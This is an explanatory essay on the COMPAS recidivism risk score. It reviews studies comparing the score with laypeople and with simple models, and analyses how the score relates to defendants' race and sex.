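Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared the score's predictions with people's in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). In Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Dressel said they had looked for research proving that such tools predict better than people and found none.

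They drew 1,000 defendants at random from the two-year file and wrote a short description of each, with seven facts:

- age
- sex
- the current charge
- whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour
- the number of adult prior offences
- the number of juvenile felonies
- the number of juvenile misdemeanours

They then recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service where anyone can do small online tasks for pay. Each participant read descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw whether they were right and their average accuracy so far. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if their accuracy was above 65%. There were 400 participants, and 20 of them judged each defendant. A second wave of participants did the same task with the defendant's race added to the description.

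Individual participants' accuracy in the first wave ranged from 38% to 80%, according to *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak 2019), a reanalysis of the same responses. The mean was 62% and the median 64%. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time on the same 1,000 people. When Dressel and Farid took the majority of the twenty answers for each defendant, it was right 67.0% of the time, or 66.5% when participants knew the defendant's race. The difference between the majority's accuracy and that of COMPAS was not statistically significant.

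Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the crowd and COMPAS agreed on 692 of the 1,000 defendants. Combined with the two accuracy figures, this means that both were right on 507 defendants, both were wrong on 185, only the crowd was right on 163, and only COMPAS was right on 145. When they agreed, they were right 73% of the time. When they disagreed, the crowd was right 53% of the time and COMPAS 47%.

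Dressel and Farid concluded that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". In September 2018 Holsinger, Lowenkamp and other specialists in risk assessment objected in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the article had passed over decades of studies in which statistical methods beat professional judgement. They also pointed out that COMPAS had outperformed *individual* participants by a statistically significant margin, which Dressel and Farid played down as "just barely". A bail judge decides alone, so the individual result is arguably more relevant, though a gap of two or three points is small.

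Holsinger and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the study's design. The laypeople were given facts already selected as relevant, whereas a court file contains much that is irrelevant or misleading. They also received constant feedback, which amounted to training, while judges rarely learn what became of the people they released. Holsinger and colleagues expected laypeople to do much worse without this help.

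Bansak pointed out that agencies often want a probability, and a yes-or-no test can't show whether someone's probabilities are accurate. He treated the share of the twenty participants who answered "yes" as the crowd's estimate, and measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for an arrest, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% for everyone gets 0.25. The crowd did barely better, at 0.240. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability, got between about 0.20 and 0.22 from the same seven facts. The crowd was overconfident, with too many near-unanimous votes. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid had never presented the votes as probabilities. He also tested statistical models in general, so his result isn't evidence in favour of COMPAS itself.

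### Taking the help away

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and varied the conditions that critics had objected to. It collected 32,250 predictions from 645 Mechanical Turk participants, who now gave a probability on a 30-point scale. A randomly chosen group received feedback. Participants predicted any new arrest for Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants, and also violent arrests, which are much rarer. Two more datasets came from agencies that used the LSI-R, the revised version of the Canadian inventory that COMPAS's founders had set out to improve on.

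The Broward results, next to the trivial forecast, were:

| Share of correct predictions | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants with such an arrest | 48% | 11% |
| "No" for everyone | 52% | 89% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |

The first column reproduces the original finding, which changes little without feedback. Holsinger and colleagues were therefore wrong about that case but right about the second column, where participants without feedback did very badly. Those participants predicted far too many arrests, even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback corrected most of this error, as participants gradually learned to answer "no" more often.

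In the second column, COMPAS beats the participants by 29 points but only equals the trivial forecast. Lin and colleagues converted its scores into probabilities, and because so few people are arrested for violence, hardly anyone's probability exceeds 50%. This method gives the violence score an accuracy of 89%, compared with 70% under ProPublica's cut-off, without changing how the score ranks people. The main thing the participants lacked was a sense of how rare violent arrests are.

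The first column overstates how common new arrests were, a flaw neither team could easily have seen in 2018. Lin and colleagues call it the "balanced" case because 48% of the sample had a new arrest, but the sample comes from the uncorrected file, and the real share in Broward was nearer 36%. Laypeople therefore matched COMPAS under conditions that were partly created by ProPublica's filter.

Lin and colleagues tested whether more information improves predictions, using the LSI-R data. These cover 311 people under supervision in a midwestern state and 1,954 on probation in a southwestern one. Some participants saw only age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw a paragraph with ten risk factors, such as work, drinking and friends. The more detailed description hardly changed the accuracy of the participants or the statistical model, because "no" remained the best answer in almost every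 case. It did help the model rank people by risk, but participants made little use of the extra information.

One measure of that advantage is the share of eventual recidivists who were in the half of each group that a forecaster rated riskiest. Random guessing would give 50%. In the southwestern data, the share was 58% for participants who had the full description but no feedback, 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own model. In the midwestern data, the figures were 57%, 62% and 66%. People given only the short description did about as well as the tools.

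These advantages are real, and large in one of the two datasets. But they were measured for the LSI-R, because the Broward file has no such detail to show participants. The people making the predictions were also not judges. Lin and colleagues note that even their longer descriptions contained nothing irrelevant, so a real case file might widen the gap. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results.

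### Two facts instead of a questionnaire

Dressel and Farid's other finding, that a simple model predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, has held up better. Their logistic regression on the seven facts was 66.6% accurate, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A model using only age and the number of prior convictions did just as well, at 66.8%. Lin and colleagues, using their own model and the short descriptions, got 68%, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

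A blog post, *Recidivism*, found an even shorter rule in the same data using OneR, a method that looks for the single most useful fact. The rule predicts that anyone with more than two prior offences will have a new arrest and that nobody else will. It was right for 65.7% of the 1,443 people set aside for testing. COMPAS has a 137-item questionnaire and should be clearly more accurate than that.

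equivant, besides insisting on six inputs rather than 137, objected that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample on which to validate their results. The two researchers answered, in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the number of inputs makes no difference to their point: two facts still did as well as COMPAS. On this they seem to be right. If anything, the correction makes their result less surprising, because a model with six inputs, some of them based on age and criminal record, has less to set it apart from a model with two.

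The complaint about validation has more merit. Researchers fitted the simple models to Broward defendants and tested them on other Broward defendants, while Northpointe had built COMPAS on people elsewhere. Prediction tools often do worse in a new place, so the simple models probably had an advantage. That advantage can't be very large for a rule that uses only one or two facts, because it has little room to adapt to local quirks. Still, nobody can tell from the Broward data alone whether "more than two priors" would predict as well in another county, where police and prosecutors may create criminal records differently.

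It is less certain why so little information predicts rearrest so well. Bansak also found that age and prior charges had the most predictive power in his models, and he saw two possible explanations: rearrest may be inherently hard to predict, or the data may lack facts that would help. The LSI-R results suggest that extra facts can improve a ranking. Yet COMPAS has answers about drugs, work and friends, and in Broward they gave it no visible advantage. The score is closely related to age in particular. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) used the decile score to identify defendants under 25 and found a concordance only slightly lower than for rearrest.

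More complex models don't seem to predict recidivism much better than simple ones. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review of recidivism models, found that logistic regression performs about as well as methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

A short rule that predicts as well as a commercial product has practical advantages, because a defendant can check it and a clerk has fewer chances to mistype an answer. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an attempt to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula from public data, suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. Defendants would have difficulty discovering such a mistake because the formula is secret and the questionnaire is long. COMPAS also produces needs scales that probation officers use to plan treatment. A rule based on age and priors can't replace these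 scales, but they are much less useful to a judge deciding on release before trial.

Recent evidence on how well COMPAS predicts new arrests is scarce. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, January 2026), a draft report prepared for the jail, covers 40,170 bookings between 2021 and 2024, but it tests whether the tool's security levels predict rule-breaking inside the jail. About 14% of the bookings involved at least one infraction. The jail gives the questionnaire only to people who stay long enough for a full classification, which can take up to 72 hours, so many of those who leave quickly never get a score. Their later arrests would matter most for a study of pretrial release.

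## How strongly the score goes with race, and why

Black defendants in Broward County received higher COMPAS recidivism scores than white defendants. The counts that Larson and colleagues made from the two-year file give these totals:

| | Low score | Medium or high score | Share with a medium or high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,522 | 2,174 | 59% |
| White defendants | 1,600 | 854 | 35% |

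The gap is 24 percentage points. Its causes are much harder to establish than its size, partly because the formula is secret and partly because people mean different things when they say that a score depends on race.

### A small correlation and a large gap

A correlation coefficient expresses how closely two variables move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate one here, count each Black defendant as 1 and each white defendant as 0, and count a medium or high score as 1 and a low score as 0. Then multiply the two cells of the table that fit the pattern (Black with a higher score, white with a low one), subtract the product of the two cells that break it, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

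correlation = (2,174 × 1,600 − 1,522 × 854) ÷ √(3,696 × 2,454 × 3,028 × 3,122) = 0.235

The square of this number is 0.055, so about 6% of the variation in the risk category goes with race. The other 94% is variation among people of the same race.

Race correlates less strongly with recorded recidivism than with the score. In the same file, 1,901 of the 3,696 Black defendants (51%) and 966 of the 2,454 white defendants (39%) had a new arrest within two years. The gap is 12 points and the correlation is 0.12, so race accounts for a little over 1% of the variation in recorded recidivism. Both percentages are too high because the file still includes 998 recidivists who, Barenstein found, should have been excluded.

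Researchers usually call a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 small, and 6% sounds close to nothing. Yet a gap of 24 points is large for anyone who has to live with the scores. The two descriptions are compatible because they come from the same number. For two yes-or-no variables, the correlation is the gap between the groups, adjusted for how evenly each variable splits people:

correlation = gap × (standard deviation of race ÷ standard deviation of the score category) = 0.240 × (0.490 ÷ 0.500) = 0.235

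Both variables split these defendants roughly in half, so the adjustment hardly matters, and a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points.

The 6% sounds smaller because it measures how well race predicts one person's score. Without any information about a defendant, the best guess is always "low", which would be right 51% of the time. Someone who knew each defendant's race, and guessed "medium or high" for Black defendants and "low" for white ones, would be right 61% of the time. That improvement is modest, but among 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, 240 more Black defendants than white ones would be labeled medium or high.

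Any score that predicts imperfectly will correlate more strongly with group membership than the outcome does, even if nothing is wrong with the score. The difference between the two correlations therefore doesn't show that COMPAS doubles a real difference in recidivism. In the two-year file, 61% of people with a medium or high score had a new arrest, compared with 31% of people with a low score, a difference of 30 points. If a person's label captured everything that race has to do with arrests, the 24-point racial gap in labels would produce a gap in arrests of only 0.24 × 30, or about 7 points. The recorded gap is larger, at 12 points.

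The decile scores show the same pattern. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (Matloff, 2022) gives mean scores of 5.28 out of 10 for Black defendants, 3.67 for white defendants and 3.32 for Hispanic defendants. Larson and colleagues found that white defendants cluster at the low scores, while Black defendants are spread fairly evenly from 1 to 10. Northpointe defines the deciles so that its norm group, the people against whom it ranks everyone, is spread evenly, with a mean of 5.5. Broward's Black defendants therefore score much like the norm group, and its white defendants score lower.

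Other risk scores show similar racial gaps, and Larson and colleagues cite two studies of them. In a 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp found that Black offenders had higher average scores on the federal courts' own tool, and concluded that bias did not explain the difference. In a 2013 study of the Level of Service Inventory, Canadian researchers found that ethnic minorities scored higher, more consistently in the United States than in Canada. They thought that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of recidivism itself.

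The score is correlated with race. This correlation alone does not establish that COMPAS gives Black defendants higher scores than otherwise similar white defendants, or that race causes the higher scores, though both claims are often made alongside it. A score based only on age would also correlate with race if the members of one group were younger on average.

### ProPublica's comparison of similar defendants

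To compare similar defendants, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 people. It estimated how the odds of a medium or high score rather than a low one varied with race, sex, age, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica included the new arrest to compare people who went on to have the same record, but it is an odd control because nobody could have known about it when the software calculated the score.

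The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. ProPublica reported the result as Black defendants being "45 percent more likely" to get a higher score. The step from one number to the other depends on a reference person: a white man aged 25 to 45, with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest. For him the model has only its constant, −1.526. For a Black man who is identical in those respects, it adds 0.477:

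white defendant: odds = e^(−1.526) = 0.217, a probability of 17.9%

Black defendant: odds = e^(−1.526 + 0.477) = 0.350, a probability of 25.9%

Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives 1.45, hence the 45 percent. The coefficient multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, 1.61, but it doesn't multiply everyone's probability by the same factor. Using the model's other coefficients, one can work out the comparison for different men, all with a felony charge and no later arrest:

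| | White | Black | Black defendant more likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45, no priors | 5.3% | 8.3% | 56% |
| 25 to 45, no priors | 17.9% | 25.9% | 45% |
| Under 25, five priors | 75.5% | 83.3% | 10% |

ProPublica's statement is therefore correct for one type of defendant, but readers have generally applied it to all defendants. The difference in percentage points, which is easier to compare with the raw gap, is 3 for the first pair and about 8 for the other two. With a coefficient of 0.477, it cannot exceed 12 points, half the raw gap of 24. According to this model, at least half of the gap between Black and white defendants reflects the other variables in the regression.

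Race also predicts the score less strongly than some of those facts do. The coefficient for being under 25 is 1.308, nearly three times the coefficient for being Black. Each prior offence adds 0.269, so being Black goes with about the same increase as 1.8 additional priors. The coefficient for Hispanic defendants is negative, at −0.428, which means they were less likely than white defendants with similar records to get a higher score.

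For the violence score, the coefficient for Black defendants is larger, at 0.659. The same reference person has a 9.6% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and a 17.0% chance if he is Black, which is the 77% increase ProPublica reported. That figure is less reliable because the regression used the sample of 4,020 people, which included too many violent recidivists.

### How much of the gap remains

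Matloff, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, wanted a measure that a jury could follow. He asked how the average score of white defendants would change if COMPAS treated them as it treats Black defendants with the same characteristics.

He fitted a model to the Black defendants alone, predicting their decile scores from age, sex, prior offences and three counts of juvenile offences. He then applied that model to the white defendants, which raised their mean score from 3.67 to 4.19. Applying a model fitted to white defendants to the Black defendants lowered their mean from 5.28 to 4.78.

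The second exercise splits the gap of 1.61 deciles into two parts:

- 4.78 − 3.67 = 1.11, the part that goes with differences in age, sex and recorded offences
- 5.28 − 4.78 = 0.50, the part that remains when those are the same

About two thirds of the gap thus comes from recorded differences between the groups. Black defendants more often have prior arrests, which probably explains much of this portion, according to Sam Corbett-Davies and other critics of ProPublica quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. No regression on this file can show how far those arrests reflect policing. The remaining third, half a decile, is roughly in line with ProPublica's result.

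In both studies, "otherwise similar" means similar only in the columns of the public file, which leaves out the answers about work and drugs. If Black defendants in Broward had more trouble finding work, for example, both studies would attribute the resulting difference in scores to race.

### The curve in the age effect

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her co-authors Caroline Wang and Beau Coker raised a different objection to ProPublica's regression. They argued that the regression handles age badly and that this creates a false effect of race.

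They first try to isolate the part of the formula that depends on age. In Northpointe's published formula, only current age and age at first arrest can lower a raw score, so the lowest possible score at any age belongs to someone whose first arrest is the present one and who has no other risk factors. If the data include such a person at most ages, a plot of raw scores against age will have a clean lower edge that shows the effect of age alone.

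In the Broward data the edge is a curve, although that formula lowers the score by the same amount for each year of age and so should produce a straight line. The general recidivism raw score falls by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 from there to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violence score falls even more steeply among the youngest, by 0.2 points a year until nearly age 22.

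ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands, so it treated a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age. On the reconstructed curve, age alone makes their raw scores differ by 0.78 points. Black defendants in these data are younger on average, so using broad age bands can make the effect of race look larger than it is. Suppose the typical Black defendant in the middle band was 30 and the typical white defendant 35. The Black defendant's raw score would be 0.26 points higher because of age, but the regression would attribute that difference to race.

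Rudin and her co-authors also repeated ProPublica's regression on data they had processed themselves, keeping only people with a full two years of records after the screening. They still got a large coefficient for Black defendants, 0.521, so the 998 misplaced recidivists did not produce ProPublica's result. But their regression used the same three age bands, so it has the same weakness.

In their main test, they subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score. They then used four statistical methods to predict the remainder from the available items on criminal history, first without the person's race and then with it. The figures below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical prediction error in raw-score points.

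| General recidivism score, after subtracting age | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* concludes that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. Adding race barely improved predictions of the recidivism score, and the results for the violence score were much the same.

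"Weakly", like a correlation of 0.24, can be misread to mean that the difference between the groups is negligible. Including race in the linear model reduced the average squared error from 0.328 to 0.316, so race is little help in predicting an individual's score. But if two groups of equal size differ by d points, a model that ignores the groups has an average squared error larger by d² ÷ 4. Setting d² ÷ 4 equal to the reduction, about 0.0125, gives a d of 0.22. These small improvements are therefore roughly what one would see if Black defendants had raw scores 0.2 points higher than other people of the same age and record. That difference is the full width of the eighth decile in Northpointe's composite norm group.

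Matloff's results also bear on the objection, because he used age in years instead of three bands and tried random forests as well as a linear model. Random forests can fit a curve without its shape being specified in advance. With them, the white defendants' mean rose by 0.48 deciles, compared with 0.52 in the linear model, and the Black defendants' mean fell by 0.55, compared with 0.50. If the curve in the age effect had produced the whole racial difference, the difference should have largely vanished with random forests. Rudin and her co-authors were probably right that ProPublica modeled age incorrectly, but that mistake doesn't seem to account for the racial difference.

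### What the company replied

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied on the company's behalf. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and respond to their main objections in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.

On age, Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the guide gives practitioners "a clearly informal description" of the violence score, and that transformations of variables are beyond its scope. Rudin and her co-authors objected ("It is an equation!") that a practitioner or reporter could easily read it as they had. On the question of race, Jackson and Mendoza's reply helps Rudin's case more than it hurts it, because if the company transforms age before weighting it, the effect of age may well be curved, and anyone who relied on the published formula would have modelled it wrongly.

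The company's second objection is more serious. COMPAS counts a person's past arrests, but the reconstruction counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. The reconstruction had also found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score, which led to the suggestion that COMPAS might rely instead on questions closer to social class, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. When Rudin and colleagues redid the plot with arrests, the pattern was clearer, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. Counting arrests may also change the estimate for race. If charges are a poor measure of the record that COMPAS uses, some of that record's effect can be wrongly attributed to race, and even the 0.2 points may be too high.

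Jackson and Mendoza also noticed that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest, from which much can be inferred about a person's current age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of that variable and found none. Neither side can settle this from public data, because only the company can check the formula.

### What it would mean for race to cause a score

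The claim that race causes the score is harder to test because it isn't clear what the test would be. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, cite the statistical maxim "no causation without manipulation", which means that it makes little sense to speak of a variable's effect if nobody could change the variable even in principle. Changing the race entered on a form would leave the score the same, because Northpointe's software doesn't use race. No experimenter can give a defendant a different race from birth, along with the neighbourhood, school and encounters with the police that might have come with it.

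A variable that a formula ignores can still matter a great deal to its results. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, call this a "bouncing" contribution, because the variable has to go through another input to reach the result. In their example, an algorithm's output is simply x₂, and x₂ is itself partly determined by x₁:

x₂ = α × x₁ + random noise

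They measure the influence of x₁ in two ways. The first is the share of the variation in the output that goes with x₁, whether directly or through correlated inputs. This share is above zero and grows with α. The second measure leaves out what x₁ contributes through its correlation with other inputs, and it is exactly zero. For race and the COMPAS risk category, the first measure is the 6% from the start of this section, and the second is zero because race is not an input. People who disagree about whether COMPAS is blind to race may only be using different measures.

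Mase and colleagues think a good method should be able to assign importance to a variable that was not an input to the algorithm, though they acknowledge that this is controversial. Allowing this seems more useful for COMPAS, because the dispute was never about whether the software takes race as an input.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, tried to separate the routes by which race could be connected with the score. They distinguish:

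- a direct effect, which is the change in the score if a person's race were different but their record stayed the same
- an indirect effect, which is the change if the record became what it would have been for someone of another race
- a spurious effect, which is the difference due to common causes of both race and score, such as where a person was born

Data alone can't determine these quantities, so the method produces a range of values consistent with the data and with a diagram whose arrows show which variables can influence which. To draw the diagram, Rho and colleagues ran an algorithm that looks for variables that remain associated when others are held fixed, then removed arrows they judged impossible. They reduced every variable to two values, such as whether a defendant had more than two prior offences and whether the score was above 5.

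In the raw data, Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than other defendants to score above 5. Rho and colleagues report direct and indirect effects of zero and a spurious effect of 23.5 to 27.7 points.

The diagram for these data has no chain of arrows leading from race to the score, so both of the effects reported as zero were fixed at that value before the calculation began, and the spurious effect had to equal the entire gap. The two zeros are therefore not estimates, and they don't prove that race has no causal influence on the score. The range of 23.5 to 27.7 is little more than the raw gap of 25.4 with a margin of uncertainty around it.

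There is reason to doubt the diagram Rho and colleagues used for COMPAS, which has no arrow from race to criminal record. The example they use to introduce their method does have that arrow, because a judge may be stricter with some people for the same act. If judges or police in Broward ever behaved that way, part of the gap is an indirect effect of race that the COMPAS diagram leaves out.

They would still consider the spurious effect unfair, for example if an algorithm gives people higher scores because of where they live, and area is correlated with race. That is a reasonable position, but it is a judgement about fairness that the estimates neither support nor undermine.

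### The claim of 12% to 19%

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, by contrast, write that race "actually causes higher risk scores" and that, all else being equal, the average Black person's score is 12% to 19% higher than that of the rest of the population.

This range comes from three techniques. The first gives more weight to people whose traits are uncommon in their own group, so that Black and non-Black people match overall on traits such as age. The second pairs each Black person with a similar non-Black person and discards anyone without a match. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to group similar people and compares scores within each group. The estimates run from 0.124 to 0.190, and their agreement looks reassuring.

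All three techniques can equalise only characteristics that are in the data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but the table of variables in their Appendix A has no count of prior offences, charge, income or address. It lists sex, year of birth, language, marital status, legal and custody status, the agency that did the screening, and some details of the assessment. Custody status gives a little information about a person's past, since someone on probation must have had a case, but that person could have one prior arrest or ten. In Matloff's analysis, age, sex and recorded offences accounted for two thirds of the gap between Black and white defendants. An estimate that leaves out the offences can't separate an effect of race from an effect of a longer record.

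The recommended level of supervision, another variable in the table, may distort the estimate in the opposite direction. It presumably follows from the COMPAS scores, so people with the same recommendation would already have similar scores, and comparing only them would hide most of any difference. Since one flaw inflates the estimate and the other shrinks it, the result could be too high or too low.

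The 60,789 rows mix three different scales, and the units of the estimates are also uncertain. If the estimates are in decile points, 0.19 is a fifth of a point, or about 5% of the average score of 3.6, not 19%. If they are differences in the share of people at high risk, 0.19 means 19 percentage points, but the threshold is unclear because the article starts "high risk" at 6 in the main text and at 5 in the appendix. The standard errors, around 0.015 to 0.017, fit decile points better, since a share estimated from so many rows should have smaller ones. The standard errors are also probably too small, because the calculation seems to treat each person's three rows as three people.

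The studies also disagree about whether Hispanic people score higher or lower, which adds to the doubt. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report scores 5% to 9% higher than those of the rest of the population, although one of the matching estimates in their appendix is nearly 20%. In ProPublica's regression, Hispanic defendants were less likely than similar white defendants to get a higher score. In Matloff's analysis, Hispanic defendants averaged 3.32, and would have averaged 3.77 if COMPAS had treated them like white defendants and 4.36 if it had treated them like Black defendants. The raw file includes people on probation, which could explain some of the disagreement, but a reversal in direction is harder to explain. The missing criminal records are an obvious possible cause.

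### A calculation nobody seems to have published

The regressions, matching methods and causal diagrams are all attempts to infer from outside what someone with the formula could work out directly. A raw COMPAS score is a weighted sum, so the gap between two groups' average raw scores is a sum as well:

gap in raw scores = (weight 1 × gap in input 1) + (weight 2 × gap in input 2) + …

This holds even if the company first applies a nonlinear function to age, as long as each input enters the sum separately. The calculation would give the exact number of points that come from age, past arrests, drugs, and work and education. It would also show whether the half decile left over in Matloff's analysis comes from the questions about jobs and schooling.

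The company has the weights, and Broward's sheriff has the questionnaire answers. The sheriff may also have the weights, because Jackson and Mendoza wrote, in a passage that Rudin and colleagues quote, that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables and scoring process.

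## How the score goes with sex

The COMPAS recidivism score has much less to do with a defendant's sex than with race. The two-year file covers 1,395 women and 5,819 men, so about one defendant in five is a woman. Matloff gives mean decile scores of 4.05 for women and 4.50 for men. To turn that gap into a correlation, count each man as 1 and each woman as 0:

correlation = gap × (standard deviation of sex ÷ standard deviation of the score) = 0.45 × (0.395 ÷ 2.87) = 0.06

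The 2.87 is the standard deviation of scores spread evenly from 1 to 10. Broward's scores lean towards the low end, so their true standard deviation may be a little different, but it would have to be below 1.8 for the correlation to reach 0.1. Sex is associated with roughly 0.4% of the variation in scores. Its correlation with the risk categories is even weaker. According to the counts in Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, 42% of women and 47% of men had a medium or high score, a correlation of 0.04. The correlation for race was 0.235.

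It would be a mistake to conclude that a score means the same thing for a woman as for a man.

### Lower on average, higher for the same record

In ProPublica's regression, which compares people of the same age, race and recorded history, women have higher scores than men. The coefficient for women is 0.221 (standard error 0.080), slightly less than the coefficient for one extra prior offence. The reference defendant, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, has a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score, and an otherwise identical woman has a 21.3% chance. Larson and colleagues reported this as a 19.4% relative increase and found it surprising given women's lower levels of crime.

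The regression also controls for later arrests, but the result doesn't depend on that. Matloff left later arrests out and found that women's mean score would fall from 4.05 to 3.60 if COMPAS scored them as it scores men with the same characteristics. Men's mean score would rise from 4.50 to 5.04 if it scored them as it scores women. When he repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the data, the difference for women was 0.46 deciles, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.56.

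A small invented example shows how women can score lower on average and still score higher than comparable men. Suppose every defendant has either a short or a long criminal record:

| | Mean score, short record | Mean score, long record | Share with a long record | Mean score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.00 | 6.00 | 50% | 4.50 |
| Women | 3.45 | 6.45 | 20% | 4.05 |

Women score 0.45 deciles higher than men in both columns, but their overall mean is 0.45 lower because far fewer of them have long records. If they were scored like men, they would average 3.60. The shares are made up, but the three means match Matloff's. Based on those means, women's shorter records alone would put them 0.90 deciles below men, but something in the scoring offsets half of that difference.

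It is unclear where it disappears. According to the sheriff's 2010 validation study, Broward's version was not calibrated separately for men and women, so a man and a woman with identical answers should have received identical scores. If so, the extra points for women probably come from answers missing from the public file. Women may report more drug problems or less steady work than men with the same criminal record, and a regression that leaves out those answers will attribute the extra points to sex.

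Another possibility is that by 2013 the county was ranking people against a norm group of their own sex, which is Northpointe's default. If women's raw scores are generally lower, the same raw score ranks higher among women than among men, so a woman gets a higher decile than a man with the same raw score. ProPublica's raw file lists both raw scores and deciles, so someone could check this by comparing the deciles of men and women with equal raw scores.

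On the violence scale the difference is reversed. The coefficient for women is −0.729, so the reference defendant has a 9.6% chance of a medium or high score if male and 4.9% if female. This is easier to explain, because the violence formula includes a history of violence, while the regression counts prior offences without separating out the violent ones. A woman with three priors probably has fewer violent ones than a man with three.

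### What the small correlation hides

A correlation between sex and the score can show that women score lower than men, but not whether their scores are low enough to match their lower risk. In the two-year file, 47% of the men and 36% of the women had a new arrest, a gap of nearly 12 percentage points, while the gap in medium or high scores was only 4.5 points. The new-arrest rate was about 30 points higher among people with medium or high scores than among low scorers, so the gap in scores would account for little more than one point of the gap in arrests (0.30 × 4.5). Sorting people into low and medium or high scores therefore misses most of the difference in risk between women and men. For race, by contrast, the gap in medium or high scores was twice the gap in arrests.

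The result is that the same label goes with different risks:

| Share with a new arrest within two years | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 51% | 64% |
| Low score | 24% | 33% |

For the high category alone (scores from 8 to 10), Larson and colleagues estimated two-year rearrest rates of 47.5% for women and 61.2% for men. They used a survival analysis, which copes better with short follow-ups. The table shows a higher rate for women even though it includes medium scorers, probably because ProPublica wrongly kept 998 recidivists in the two-year file. Barenstein showed that this inflates the rearrest rate among low scorers as well as higher ones. If the 998 are spread evenly over both sexes and all scores, the correct rates for the top row of the table are about 42% for women and 55% for men. The gap between women and men would be as wide as before, but most women with a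 medium or high score would have had no new arrest.

Downey estimates that women get scores one to two points higher than men with the same actual risk. He calculates that the warning would have the same predictive value for each sex as it has for all defendants together if the cut-off were about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. With those cut-offs, 39% of the men and 9% of the women who had no new arrest would carry a warning, and 74% of the women who were arrested again would not. At the ordinary cut-off, the false positive rate is 32% for both sexes, even though the warning's predictive value is different for men and women.

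Women can receive the high-risk label about as often as similar men and still be much less likely to be arrested again, so an audit of the labels alone can miss this problem. *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers* (2019) audited the label and found significant unequal treatment by race (0.024, standard error 0.004) but none by sex (−0.0001).

Arrest records are an uncertain measure of reoffending here too. If police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same conduct, women reoffend more than the records show, and the score overstates their risk by less than it appears to.

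### Whether a score should count sex

Buchman (2025), in a paper for a United Nations expert meeting on women, lists COMPAS among the systems that overpredict women's risk and attributes this to designs based on male behaviour. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who had disputed ProPublica's claims about race, give a simpler explanation, which is that women reoffend less often than men with similar records. A score that ignores sex will therefore overstate women's risk, even if its other inputs are chosen carefully.

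Suppose 1,000 people have the same age and record, 800 of them men with a 50% risk of rearrest and 200 of them women with a 35% risk. A score that doesn't distinguish between the sexes would rate them all at the group's average risk, 47%. That is 3 points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women. The error is larger for each woman because most of the group are men, which keeps the average close to the men's risk.

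Other tools show the same pattern. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* describes a test of the federal courts' risk tool on 14,310 offenders. The tool, which leaves out sex, predicted arrests well for both sexes but overestimated women's risk at a given score. Hamilton's *Comparing meters to yards* used data on 241,596 young people in ten states and found that gender-neutral tools were likely to place girls in too high a risk category. Including more girls in the development sample, or weighting the sexes equally, left similar problems. Building the tool separately for each sex removed them. Hamilton was developing such a tool, so he had an interest in this result, though it is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

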